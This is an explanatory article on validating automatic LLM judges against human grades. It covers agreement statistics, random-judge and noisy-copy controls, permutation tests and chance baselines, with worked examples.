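# Testing an automatic evaluator with random judges and noisy copies of human grades

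## What is being validated, and what a control is

An automatic judge is a program that grades the outputs of another program. It is now usually a large language model, which reads an answer, summary or translation and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Machine translation researchers call such a program a "metric". Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Before they trust one, they normally have it grade a sample that people have already graded, and compute how well the two sets of grades agree. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that researchers had adopted correlation with human grades as the main test of a judge, mostly without asking which aspects of the human grades the judge's grades correlate with.

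However, 85% agreement can be excellent on one set of answers and worthless on another, depending on how much agreement a judge with no information and a nearly perfect judge would each reach. Two simple controls provide these reference points. A random judge draws its grades without looking at the answers. A noisy copy is the set of human grades with a few changed at random.

### Outputs, judge and statistic

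Suppose a chatbot has written 200 answers to customers' questions. People grade each answer pass or fail, and so does a judge, with this result:

| | Humans pass | Humans fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Three things here can be good or bad: the chatbot's answers, the judge that grades them, and the agreement statistic used to evaluate the judge. People passed 140 of the answers, so the chatbot is middling. The judge made 30 grading errors, if we take the human grades as correct. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) describes a software toolkit with much the same layers. One part generates outputs, another scores them, and a third performs "meta-evaluation", which means evaluating the evaluator.

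Quality at one level implies very little about quality at the next. A terrible chatbot can have an excellent judge. If a chatbot is so good that people pass nearly everything, a judge that passes everything will agree with them almost perfectly. The fault in that case lies with the agreement statistic, which gives that judge nearly the same score as a careful one.

The random judge and the noisy copy take the judge's place in this arrangement. The experimenter made them and knows exactly how good they are, so a surprising score can only come from the statistic, the sample of human grades, or the code that joins the files and does the arithmetic. The two controls therefore test mainly the top level, and neither involves reading the answers.

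### The agreement statistics

The human grade of item $i$ is $x_i$, the judge's grade is $y_i$, and the number of items is $n$. Each grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Percent agreement is the share of items with equal grades:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of items with } x_i = y_i}{n}$$

In the example, raw agreement is (130 + 40)/200, or 85%. It doesn't account for how much agreement would be expected by chance because passes are common. On a five-point scale, it also treats a grade that is off by one point the same as a grade that is off by four.

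Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the humans and the judge give grade $k$. Humans pass 70% of the answers and the judge 75%, so $p_e$ = 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60, and kappa is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. In this plain form, kappa ignores the size and direction of disagreements, so one cannot tell from 0.625 that the judge is more lenient than the humans.

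Kappa also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often each grade occurs among the human grades. Suppose the humans and the judge each passed 198 of 200 answers but failed different ones. They would agree on 98% of the answers, but kappa would be −0.01. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) had three people label 200 items. On two questions, where the positive label applied to 5% and 99% of the items, kappa was very low even though raw agreement was 97–99%. The study therefore relied on Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to extreme base rates.

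Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of grades follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{s_x\, s_y}$$

The covariance in the numerator is calculated by subtracting from each grade the average of its own set, multiplying the two results for each item, and averaging the products. In the denominator, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the human grades and the judge's grades. The example gives a correlation of 0.630. Constant harshness or leniency doesn't affect the correlation, and neither does stretching the scale. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined judge that always scores 0.3 points below people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its grades have a correlation of 0.95 with the human grades, but a kappa of only 0.45.

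Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of grades:

$$\rho = r\big(\text{rank}(x), \text{rank}(y)\big)$$

The rank correlation depends on the order of the items, not the distances between them. With only two grades there are only two ranks, so the correlation is again 0.630.

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of items. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that humans and judge put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. The usual version, tau-b, is

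$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{T_x T_y}}$$

where $T_x$ counts the pairs to which humans gave two different grades and $T_y$ the same for the judge. This too discards distances, and in the example it too is 0.630. An older version, tau-a, divides $C - D$ by the number of all pairs, tied or not, and gives 0.251 on the same table. Worse, a judge that matched every human grade would get a tau-a of only 0.42, because so many pairs of answers share a grade. A reader who sees "Kendall's tau = 0.25" and assumes that the scale ends at 1 will think much less of this judge than it deserves.

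Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grades, so lower is better:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - y_i|$$

For pass/fail grades it is the share of disagreements, here 0.15. It doesn't show whether the judge grades too high or too low. It also doesn't correct for chance, so a judge that always returns the middle grade looks good wherever human grades cluster in the middle.

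Two statistics in the same table may describe different items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 language-model judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers for which the experts could prefer either answer or call a tie. They warn that a judge with "85% agreement" there has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can explain only part of it, since 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78 with three equally common labels and 0.70 with two. Most of the gap probably arises because their percentage leaves out every item that the experts called a tie, while kappa presumably includes those items.

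### What a lone figure leaves open

*AMA-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents remember long sequences of events. To validate its judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, *AMA-Bench* compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 300 answers by another model, GPT-5.2. At least two people labeled each answer as correct or not, and the majority label was used for the comparison. The judge reached 92.67% accuracy, which the paper takes as "indicating reliable alignment with human judgment".

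The paper also prints the four counts behind the percentage, which many papers don't. They show that people marked 205 answers correct, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 68.3%. They also give a kappa of about 0.83, which is a good result. The percentage alone would not distinguish this result from a much weaker one. If a stronger model got 95% of the questions right and the judge kept the same error rates, the judge's accuracy would still be 92.7%, but kappa would fall to about 0.53 and the program that always answers "yes" would beat the judge with 95%.

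The upper end of the scale is harder to determine because the paper does not report how often the annotators disagreed before the majority vote. If two careful people agree on about 93% of such answers, a better judge may have little left to gain, but if they agree on 99%, this judge could still improve a lot.

Adding a p-value does not help much. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on 100 outputs, found a Pearson correlation of 0.884 for factuality, and based its claim of reliability on p-values "far below 0.001". Such a p-value rules out a judge whose grades are unrelated to the human ones. But with 100 items, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough to get below 0.001, and that is too weak to rely on. The 0.884 is more informative, but it too lacks an upper reference point.

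In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which presents a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers graded 200 items pass or fail, the same number as in the running example. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the items (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). The paper calls the agreement between reviewers the practical ceiling, meaning the highest score one can expect of a judge given the errors in the human grades.

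An automatic judge's agreement score depends on the choice of human reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies. In one of the reviewed studies, the same judge scored 0.83 when agreement with any one expert counted and 0.51 when compared with the majority of experts.

### Controls in the laboratory and in epidemiology

When an instrument's readings mean little by themselves, laboratories have long run samples with known results alongside the samples they want to learn about. The CDC (2023), the US public health agency, prescribes this in the instructions for its coronavirus test, which copies viral genetic material until it gives off a detectable glow. The negative control is water, which contains none of that material. If it glows, something has probably contaminated the reagents or the workplace. The positive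 control is RNA made in the laboratory, which must glow. If it doesn't, the reagents have failed. In either case, the laboratory must "invalidate the run and re-test", whatever the patients' samples showed. Even when both controls give the expected results, a patient's result can be wrong, since a badly taken swab can produce a false negative.

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a case even closer to judge validation. Researchers were screening compounds that might stop bacteria from forming a protective film. Wells with no compound should show 0% inhibition, and wells with an antibiotic of proven effect should show 100%. These controls check the assay and also set the two ends of the scale used to measure every candidate compound, so an error at either end makes the readings in between suspect.

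Epidemiologists cannot run a blank sample, as a laboratory can, so they look for associations that ought to be absent. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the idea in their field in 2010. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates it, saying that a negative control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and must be open to the same biases. *Causal inference with observational data* recounts a classic case. Smoking is associated with suicide, and a causal path is conceivable. But smoking is associated just as strongly with homicide, where a causal path is hard to believe, so other differences between smokers and non-smokers may well explain both associations.

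Positive controls are rarer in this field, and researchers sometimes create them. They take an outcome that a drug does not cause and double its incidence in the data, so a sound method should give a relative risk of 2. The noisy copy works similarly, because it is also made from existing data to have a known answer.

A null result from a negative control is weaker evidence than it seems. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that two opposing biases can cancel and produce a null result. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as null. This advice applies to a random judge, because its kappa on 200 answers will almost never be exactly zero.

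### The random judge and the noisy copy

The random judge is a negative control. It shows what score this statistic, run by this code on these human grades, gives to a judge that has not read the answers. For kappa or a correlation, the score should be close to zero, but for percent agreement it can be far above zero, which is reason enough to run the control. An unexpectedly high score suggests a leak. For example, a script that merges two files may have overwritten the judge's column with the human one, which would give a perfect score to the random judge and to any real judge.

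The noisy copy shows what score the same statistic and code give a judge that is almost always right. An exact copy would catch some faults, but it could not show how the statistic responds to small errors. A surprisingly low score may mean that one file is sorted by date and the other by customer number, so the code compares grades of different answers. It may also mean that "pass" is 1 in one file and 0 in the other, which turns the correlation negative. Or the code may be fine and the statistic unsuited to the sample, as with tau-a on pass/fail grades or kappa on answers that nearly all pass. Without the control, a developer who saw the same low score for a real judge would naturally blame the judge and start rewriting its prompt.

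The random judge fully meets only the first of the epidemiologists' two conditions for a negative control, which is that it has no link to the quality of the answers. It meets the second only partly, because it shares the real judge's sample, human grades and code but none of its biases. If, for example, the real judge and the human graders both favour long answers, the agreement figure will be too high, but the random judge will still score close to zero.

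## What a random judge should score

A judge can grade answers without reading them in several ways, and they earn different scores. Four are worth telling apart:

- A uniform judge gives every grade the same probability. With pass/fail grades, it amounts to flipping a fair coin.
- A base-rate judge draws each grade as often as people gave it. If people passed 90% of the answers, it passes each answer with a probability of 90%.
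- A shuffle consists of the human grades themselves, put in random order.
- A constant judge gives every answer the same grade.

The shuffle and the base-rate judge are nearly the same. If people passed 180 of 200 answers, a shuffle contains exactly 180 passes, while a base-rate judge passes 180 on average and usually between 172 and 188. The constant judge's grades carry just as little information about the answers, though they aren't random. None of the four judges uses any part of the item, unlike the sentinel metrics of machine translation, which are given part of it.

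### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Let $p_k$ be the share of items to which people gave grade $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the judge gives it. An uninformed judge's grade has no connection with the human one, so the probability that both are $k$ is simply the product. Adding up the grades gives the expected agreement:

$$E[p_o] = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Suppose people pass 90% of the answers. The uniform judge agrees with them 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), while the base-rate judge and the shuffle reach 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that always says "pass" reaches 90%. A developer whose judge reaches 88% could truthfully say it does far better than a coin flip, even though it does worse than a judge that passes everything.

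On average, kappa is 0 for all of these judges. It is exactly 0 for the constant judge, because observed and chance agreement are both 90%. A random judge's kappa can differ from 0 in a single run. But for any given number of passes, the judge is equally likely to give them to any set of answers, and observed agreement averaged over all those sets equals chance agreement. Kappa is undefined when the humans and the judge both pass everything, because the formula becomes 0/0.

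By the same argument, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations have an expected value of 0 for the random judges. For a constant judge, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations and Kendall's tau-b are undefined, because their denominators contain the spread of the judge's grades, which is zero. Tau-a is still defined and equals 0. Replacing an undefined correlation with 0 does little harm here. Dropping undefined values before averaging over many small batches is more dangerous, because a real judge's average then excludes the batches in which it gave every answer the same grade.

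| Judge, when people pass 90% | Expected agreement | Kappa | Pearson's correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Base-rate | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Shuffle | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always "pass" | 90% | 0 | undefined | 0.10 |

Real judges can have lower accuracy than a constant judge, which gives every item the same label. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 contained safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and judge B 57%, but B raised fewer false alarms, so its accuracy was 90% against A's 85%. They use this case to argue that accuracy picks the wrong judge. A judge that never reported a violation would have had higher accuracy than both, at 91.7%.

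### Why a constant judge does well on mean absolute error

Always saying "pass" has the lowest mean absolute error in the table above. On longer scales a constant judge can do surprisingly well too.

Suppose people grade on a scale from 1 to 5, and the five grades make up 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the sample. A judge that always says 3 is off by 0.80 points on average. One that always says 2 or always says 4 is off by 1.20, and one that always says 1 or always says 5 is off by 2.00. A random judge is a mixture of these constant judges, so its expected error is their weighted average:

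$$E[\text{MAE}] = \sum_k q_k\, \text{MAE}_k$$

Here $\text{MAE}_k$ is the error of always answering $k$. The uniform judge gives all five grades equal weight and gets 1.44, while the base-rate judge gets 1.20. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term, so no random judge can expect to beat the best constant judge, which always gives the median human grade.

A judge could read every answer carefully but grade one point too low, except where the human grade is already 1. Its correlation with the human grades would be 0.97, but its mean absolute error would be 0.90, which is worse than always giving a 3. A developer who used only mean absolute error would reject the better judge, even though adding one point to its grades would fix nearly all of its errors.

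### Sensitivity plus specificity equals 1

For pass/fail grades, sensitivity is the share of human passes that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of human fails that it also fails. In the running example of 200 answers, these are 130/140 = 0.93 and 40/60 = 0.67. An uninformed judge passes an answer with the same probability $q$ whether people passed or failed it. Its expected sensitivity is therefore $q$ and its expected specificity is $1-q$, so the two add up to 1 however lenient the judge is.

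Statisticians subtract 1 from the sum and call the result Youden's $J$:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

It is 0 for an uninformed judge, 1 for a perfect one and 0.60 for the judge in the example. Collot and colleagues show why it matters when a judge compares chatbots. If a chatbot's true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report a pass rate of

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

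The reported difference between two chatbots is therefore the true difference multiplied by $J$. With the judge in the example, an improvement of ten percentage points shows up as six, and with an uninformed judge it doesn't show up.

Solving this equation for $\theta$ gives a way to correct for the judge's errors:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

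The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. If the judge in the example passed 80% of a new chatbot's answers, the corrected pass rate would be 78%.

For an uninformed judge, the numerator and the denominator are both zero. No other formula could recover the true pass rate from such a judge's report, because the judge reports the same pass rate for every chatbot, good or bad. Lee and colleagues assume that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires a nonzero denominator.

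Software will rarely stop with a division error, though, because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a finite sample. Suppose a coin-flipping judge matches 72 of the 140 human passes and 31 of the 60 fails. Its estimated $J$ is 0.03, not 0. If the judge passes 50% of a new chatbot's answers, the corrected pass rate is 54%, which looks reasonable, but if it passes 53%, the corrected rate is 151%.

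Judges in actual use can have a $J$ this close to zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the language model Mistral Large grade other models' answers to biology questions. On Gemma 3's answers, Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.094, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.247, so the data are consistent with an uninformed judge. On Qwen 2.5's answers, its $J$ was 0.382. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with $1/J^2$, so halving $J$ doubles the standard error. Lee and colleagues give the number of human labels at which the correction reliably reduces bias. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, that number is on the order of 3 if both are 0.9, 30 if both are 0.6, and 2,550 if both are 0.51.

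*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, considers a constant judge that flags no defects. The defect rate it reports is always zero, so multiplying that rate by a correction factor cannot recover a true rate above zero.

Longer grading scales have the same problem. In a conference poster, Lee and colleagues extend the correction to these scales by inverting a table that lists, for each human grade, the probability that the judge gives each possible grade. An uninformed judge's probabilities are the same for every human grade, so the table has no inverse.

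### The permutation distribution

The expected values above are averages over many runs, and a single run can differ a lot from them. A developer who tries one random judge on 50 answers and gets a kappa of 0.2 may start looking for a leak that doesn't exist. Another may get −0.2 and conclude that a real judge with a kappa of 0.15 is clearly informed. Shuffling the grades thousands of times and keeping every score solves this problem, and it takes only seconds because it needs no model calls. The resulting scores form the permutation distribution.

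For Pearson's correlation, its spread has an exact formula. Rescale both sets of grades to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so that the correlation is the average of the products $x_i y_i$. Shuffling makes the expected correlation 0. Because the rescaled grades add up to 0, the shuffled grades of two different items have an expected product of $-1/(n-1)$. The variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(n + \frac{n}{n-1}\right) = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

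| Items | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of shuffles, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | −0.45 to 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.14 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The table also holds for Spearman's correlation. It holds for kappa on pass/fail grades if the judge and the humans pass the same number of answers, because kappa then equals Pearson's correlation. A shuffle of the human grades always meets this condition.

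Shuffling a real judge's own grades makes a better test because it preserves the judge's leniency. In the running example, the shuffled grades would agree with the human grades on 60% of the answers on average, which is the chance agreement that kappa subtracts.

The p-value is the probability that an uninformed judge with the same mix of grades would score at least as high as the real one. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles reach the real judge's score, the obvious estimate is $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is wrong and why the right formula is

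$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the judge is uninformed, its real score is one more draw from the same distribution as the $m$ shuffled scores. It is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top $b+1$ is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. The obvious estimate, $b/m$, accepts too many uninformed judges: 9.5% of them with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%. It can also be exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

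*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact only if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original order. Ordinary software draws each shuffle independently, so it may repeat one. The formula then gives a slightly high p-value, which makes the test more cautious.

Even a weak judge can get a tiny p-value, so it is more useful to show where the real score lies relative to the whole distribution of shuffled scores. *SCRIBE* (2026) does this for language models' ratings of concept-property pairs by plotting their squared errors and correlations with human ratings next to the same statistics from 1,000 shuffles.

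Shuffling can also test whether a judge does more than tell broad groups of questions apart. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models and people judge how harmful wrong answers to questions would be. Across 1,500 questions, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.71. But the questions came from many sources, including medical and mathematical ones, and a judge could do fairly well just by rating all medical questions above all mathematical ones. Lei and colleagues therefore divided the questions into 38 groups by source and by whether they had an answer, and shuffled the models' scores only within each group, which preserved the differences between groups. None of 9,999 shuffles reached 0.71 (p = 0.0001), so the models' judgments also agree with people's within groups more than chance would explain.

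The average correlation of the shuffled scores would show how much of the 0.71 comes from the groups, which the p-value doesn't. If that average were 0.6, most of the apparent agreement would come from knowing which group a question belongs to, and if it were 0.1, very little would.

### The best uninformed judge

On some statistics, uninformed judges score differently from one another, so a developer could make a real judge look good by comparing it with a weak one. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) propose comparing it with the strongest one. Their method covers pass/fail grades. It passes a randomly chosen share $\theta$ of the items and fails the rest. At $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$ this is a constant judge, and at the human pass rate it is a shuffle of the human grades. The Dutch Draw baseline is the best expected score over all values of $\theta$.

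Suppose $P$ of $M$ items are human passes. The number of them that the judge also passes follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for drawing from an urn without putting anything back, and its average is $\theta P$. Most statistics for pass/fail grades are linear in this number once $\theta$ is fixed, so their expected values follow directly. For the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, the result is

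$$E[F_1] = \frac{2\,\theta P}{P + \theta M}$$

This rises with $\theta$, so the best uninformed judge passes everything and scores $2P/(P+M)$. That is 0.95 when the human pass rate is 90%, and 0.82 when it is 70%, as in the running example. The real judge in that example has an F1 of 0.90, which is only about 0.08 above this baseline.

For accuracy, the best uninformed judge always gives the more common grade. For kappa and Youden's $J$, every $\theta$ gives 0. The best $\theta$ is occasionally between 0 and 1. If people passed nine of ten items and the statistic is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, both constant judges score 0, and the best uninformed judge passes three items chosen at random.

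van de Bijl and colleagues also tried the baseline on five standard machine learning methods that predicted heart disease. Two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, had a lower F1 than the baseline. The test set had only about 30 patients, so bad luck may have contributed, but a method that can't clearly beat "everyone is ill" isn't ready for use.

Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no cleverer uninformed judge can do better, provided that the statistic does not depend on the order of the items and the items are in random order. Without random ordering, a fixed list of grades could match the human ones by luck.

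In the proof, the items are in random order, so any fixed list with $j$ passes has the same expected score as $j$ passes placed at random, which is a Dutch Draw. An uninformed judge may produce different lists with different probabilities, but its expected score is still a weighted average of Dutch Draw scores, so it can't exceed the best of them. The theorem covers only two grades, and Pries and colleagues leave longer scales open. For percent agreement and mean absolute error, however, an uninformed judge's expected score is a weighted average of the constant judges' scores, so it can't beat the best constant judge, whatever the number of grades.

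### The best of 20 random judges

Developers usually try several models and many prompt wordings on the same human-graded sample, then keep the best-scoring combination as the judge. The fair baseline is therefore the highest score among the same number of random judges. Yauney and Mimno (2024) worked out the expected value of that score in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*.

Suppose each of $t$ judges guesses uniformly and independently on $n$ items, with a probability $p$ of being right on each. Let $F(k)$ be the binomial probability that one judge gets at most $k$ items right. The probability that all $t$ judges get at most $k$ right is $F(k)^t$. Subtracting the probability that all get at most $k-1$ right leaves the probability that the best judge gets exactly $k$, and so the expected accuracy of the best is

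$$E[\text{best}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\big(F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\big)$$

with $F(-1) = 0$. For 20 judges, 100 items and pass/fail grades, this gives 59.3%, against 50% for a single judge. One coin-flipping judge has a probability of about 3% of getting 60 or more items right. The probability that at least one of 20 does so is 44%. If people passed half the items, the expected kappa of the luckiest judge is about 0.19.

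A judge that passes every item can be a harder baseline to beat than the best of many random judges. If people passed 90 of the 100 items, the best of 20 base-rate judges would agree with them on about 87%, while a judge that passed everything would agree on 90%. A developer should calculate both figures and use the higher one.

Yauney and Mimno checked how often the stricter baseline would change a conclusion. They gave six small language models 16 classification tasks, tried up to 200 prompts for each combination and kept the best. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat a single random guesser. In 56 of those (22%), it did not beat the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts. The share was smaller in published results they reanalysed. It was 3% and 6% in two sets of experiments with 10 prompts each, and 10% in one with 320 prompts and 1,000 items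 per task.

The stricter baseline is somewhat too strict for prompts, because 20 wordings given to the same model tend to produce similar grades and so offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 20 independent random judges. Yauney and Mimno also used both baselines to predict whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on fresh items. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often, 82% of the time against 79%, but mainly because it nearly always predicted success and most of the chosen prompts did beat chance. The stricter baseline produced fewer false predictions that a prompt would beat chance. A developer with enough human grades can avoid needing the stricter baseline by choosing the prompt on one part of the sample and testing it once on the rest, where a single random judge is again the right comparison.

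## What a noisy copy of human grades should score

A noisy copy's score depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount, so "10% noise" means little without a description of how the noise was added.

### Four recipes

The simplest way to add noise to pass/fail grades is to flip a share $\varepsilon$ of them. One can flip each grade with probability $\varepsilon$ or flip an exact number of randomly chosen grades. An exact number is better for small samples, because flipping each of 200 grades with a probability of 10% usually changes about 12 to 28 of them, and the score varies as a result. Both methods move the pass rate towards 50%. If people passed 180 of the 200 answers, flipping 20 grades turns about 18 passes into fails and two fails into passes, leaving about 164 passes.

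With more than two labels, a noisy copy needs a rule for choosing which wrong label replaces the original. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, describe two common rules. If a label is changed with probability $\varepsilon$, the first rule gives each of the $K-1$ wrong labels the same probability, $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The second uses a table of probabilities, so that similar labels replace each other more often. Equal probabilities make sense for unordered categories, but on a scale from 1 to 5 they turn a 5 into a 1 as often as into a 4.

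Ordered grades can instead move to an adjacent level, up or down with equal probability. Grades at the ends of the scale can only move inward. If they always move when selected for a change, mean absolute error is exactly $\varepsilon$, because every changed grade is off by one point. The copy uses the same few levels as people do, so it has about as many ties.

A third recipe adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, rounds to the nearest grade and clips anything beyond the ends of the scale. The end grades change only half as often as the others, because clipping returns, for example, a 5 with positive noise to 5 on a five-point scale. When $\sigma$ is small, rounding removes nearly all the noise. At $\sigma = 0.15$, fewer than one grade in 1,000 changes.

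If the noisy grades aren't rounded, a different problem arises because no two grades in the copy are equal. Suppose again that the five grades make up 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the sample. The two answers have different human grades in 74% of all pairs, but different grades in the copy in every pair. Even if the noise is too small to reverse the order of any pair, Kendall's tau-b is only $0.74/\sqrt{0.74 \times 1} = 0.86$.

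The last recipe replaces a share of the grades with random draws from all the human grades. On average, this doesn't change the spread or the ends of the scale, but a replaced grade can be off by any amount.

| Recipe, on the five-point scale above | Agreement | Kappa | Pearson's correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 20% of grades by one level | 80% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
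| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.37, rounded and clipped | 85% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.37, not rounded | 0% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Replace 20% of grades with random draws | 85% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Replacing grades gives a higher kappa than moving them by one level, but a much lower correlation, because plain kappa treats all errors alike and a few large errors can greatly lower a correlation. The unrounded copy has the highest correlation in the table but a kappa of zero, which is a good reason to make the copy in the same format as the real judge's grades.

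### Expected scores

For Gaussian noise without rounding, the correlation follows directly from its definition. The copy is $y = x + e$, where the noise $e$ has nothing to do with the human grade $x$. If the human grades have standard deviation $s$, their covariance with the copy is $s^2$ and the copy's standard deviation is $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Therefore

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

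This is 0.995 when $\sigma$ is a tenth of $s$, 0.95 when a third, 0.89 when half, and 0.71 when the two are equal.

For flipped pass/fail grades, let $\pi$ be the share of answers that people passed. The copy agrees with people on $1-\varepsilon$ of the answers and passes a share $q = \pi(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\pi)\varepsilon$. Putting $q$ into the formula for chance agreement and simplifying gives

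$$\kappa = \frac{v(1-2\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon + v(1-2\varepsilon)}, \qquad v = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $v$ is the probability that two answers drawn at random have different human grades. It is 0.50 when people pass half the answers and 0.18 when they pass 90%. With 10% of the grades flipped, the expected scores are:

| People pass | Agreement | Kappa | Pearson's correlation | Youden's $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
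| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The drop in kappa reflects a real problem with the copy. When people pass 180 of 200 answers, the copy fails 36, and people failed only 18 of those. If a developer used this copy to find bad answers, half of the answers it flagged would be ones people had passed, even though 90% of its grades are right.

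Random replacement instead makes the copy a mixture of a perfect judge and a base-rate judge, so its expected kappa is $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the base rate. When people pass 90% of the answers, most replaced passes become passes again, so replacing 20% of the grades changes only 3.6% of them. Kappa stays at 0.80 because the copy contains fewer errors.

### What this means for fixed thresholds

Many studies interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Han and colleagues, for example, list 0.41–0.60 as "moderate", 0.61–0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". The kappa of the copy with 10% of its grades flipped is "substantial" when people pass half the answers, "moderate" when they pass 90% and "slight" when they pass 99%.

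A rule that a judge must reach a kappa of 0.80 is therefore much stricter on some samples than on others. If the judge's errors are like random flips, it can get 10% of the grades wrong and still reach 0.80 when people pass half the answers, but only 4.1% when they pass 90% and 0.5% when they pass 99%. Two careful people could easily disagree on more than 0.5% of answers. Han and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also comparing each judge's kappa with the kappa between people on the same answers, which was 0.801.

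In *KappaAcc*, Bakeman (2022) argues that no value of kappa is acceptable in all circumstances, and that researchers should instead ask how accurate the observers are. His program takes a table of two observers' judgments and calculates how accurate two simulated observers would have to be to reach the same kappa, given the number of categories and how common each one is. In his example, with five categories and a kappa of 0.61, the simulated observers would have to be 82% accurate, a little below his target of 85%.

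Both of Bakeman's simulated observers make errors, whereas a noisy copy is compared with the grades it came from. In his example, a copy that was 82% accurate would have a kappa of about 0.77, rather than the 0.61 for his two observers. Which simulation is relevant depends on whether one treats the human grades as correct.

### How much noise to add

An exact copy of the human grades needs no choice of noise level, but it can hide a fault. If a script accidentally compares the human column with itself, an exact copy scores 1.00, just as it would if the script worked. A noisy copy that should have a kappa of 0.59 also scores 1.00, so the developer knows that something is wrong. Almost any known amount of noise will do for this check, as long as it is large enough to change the rounded score.

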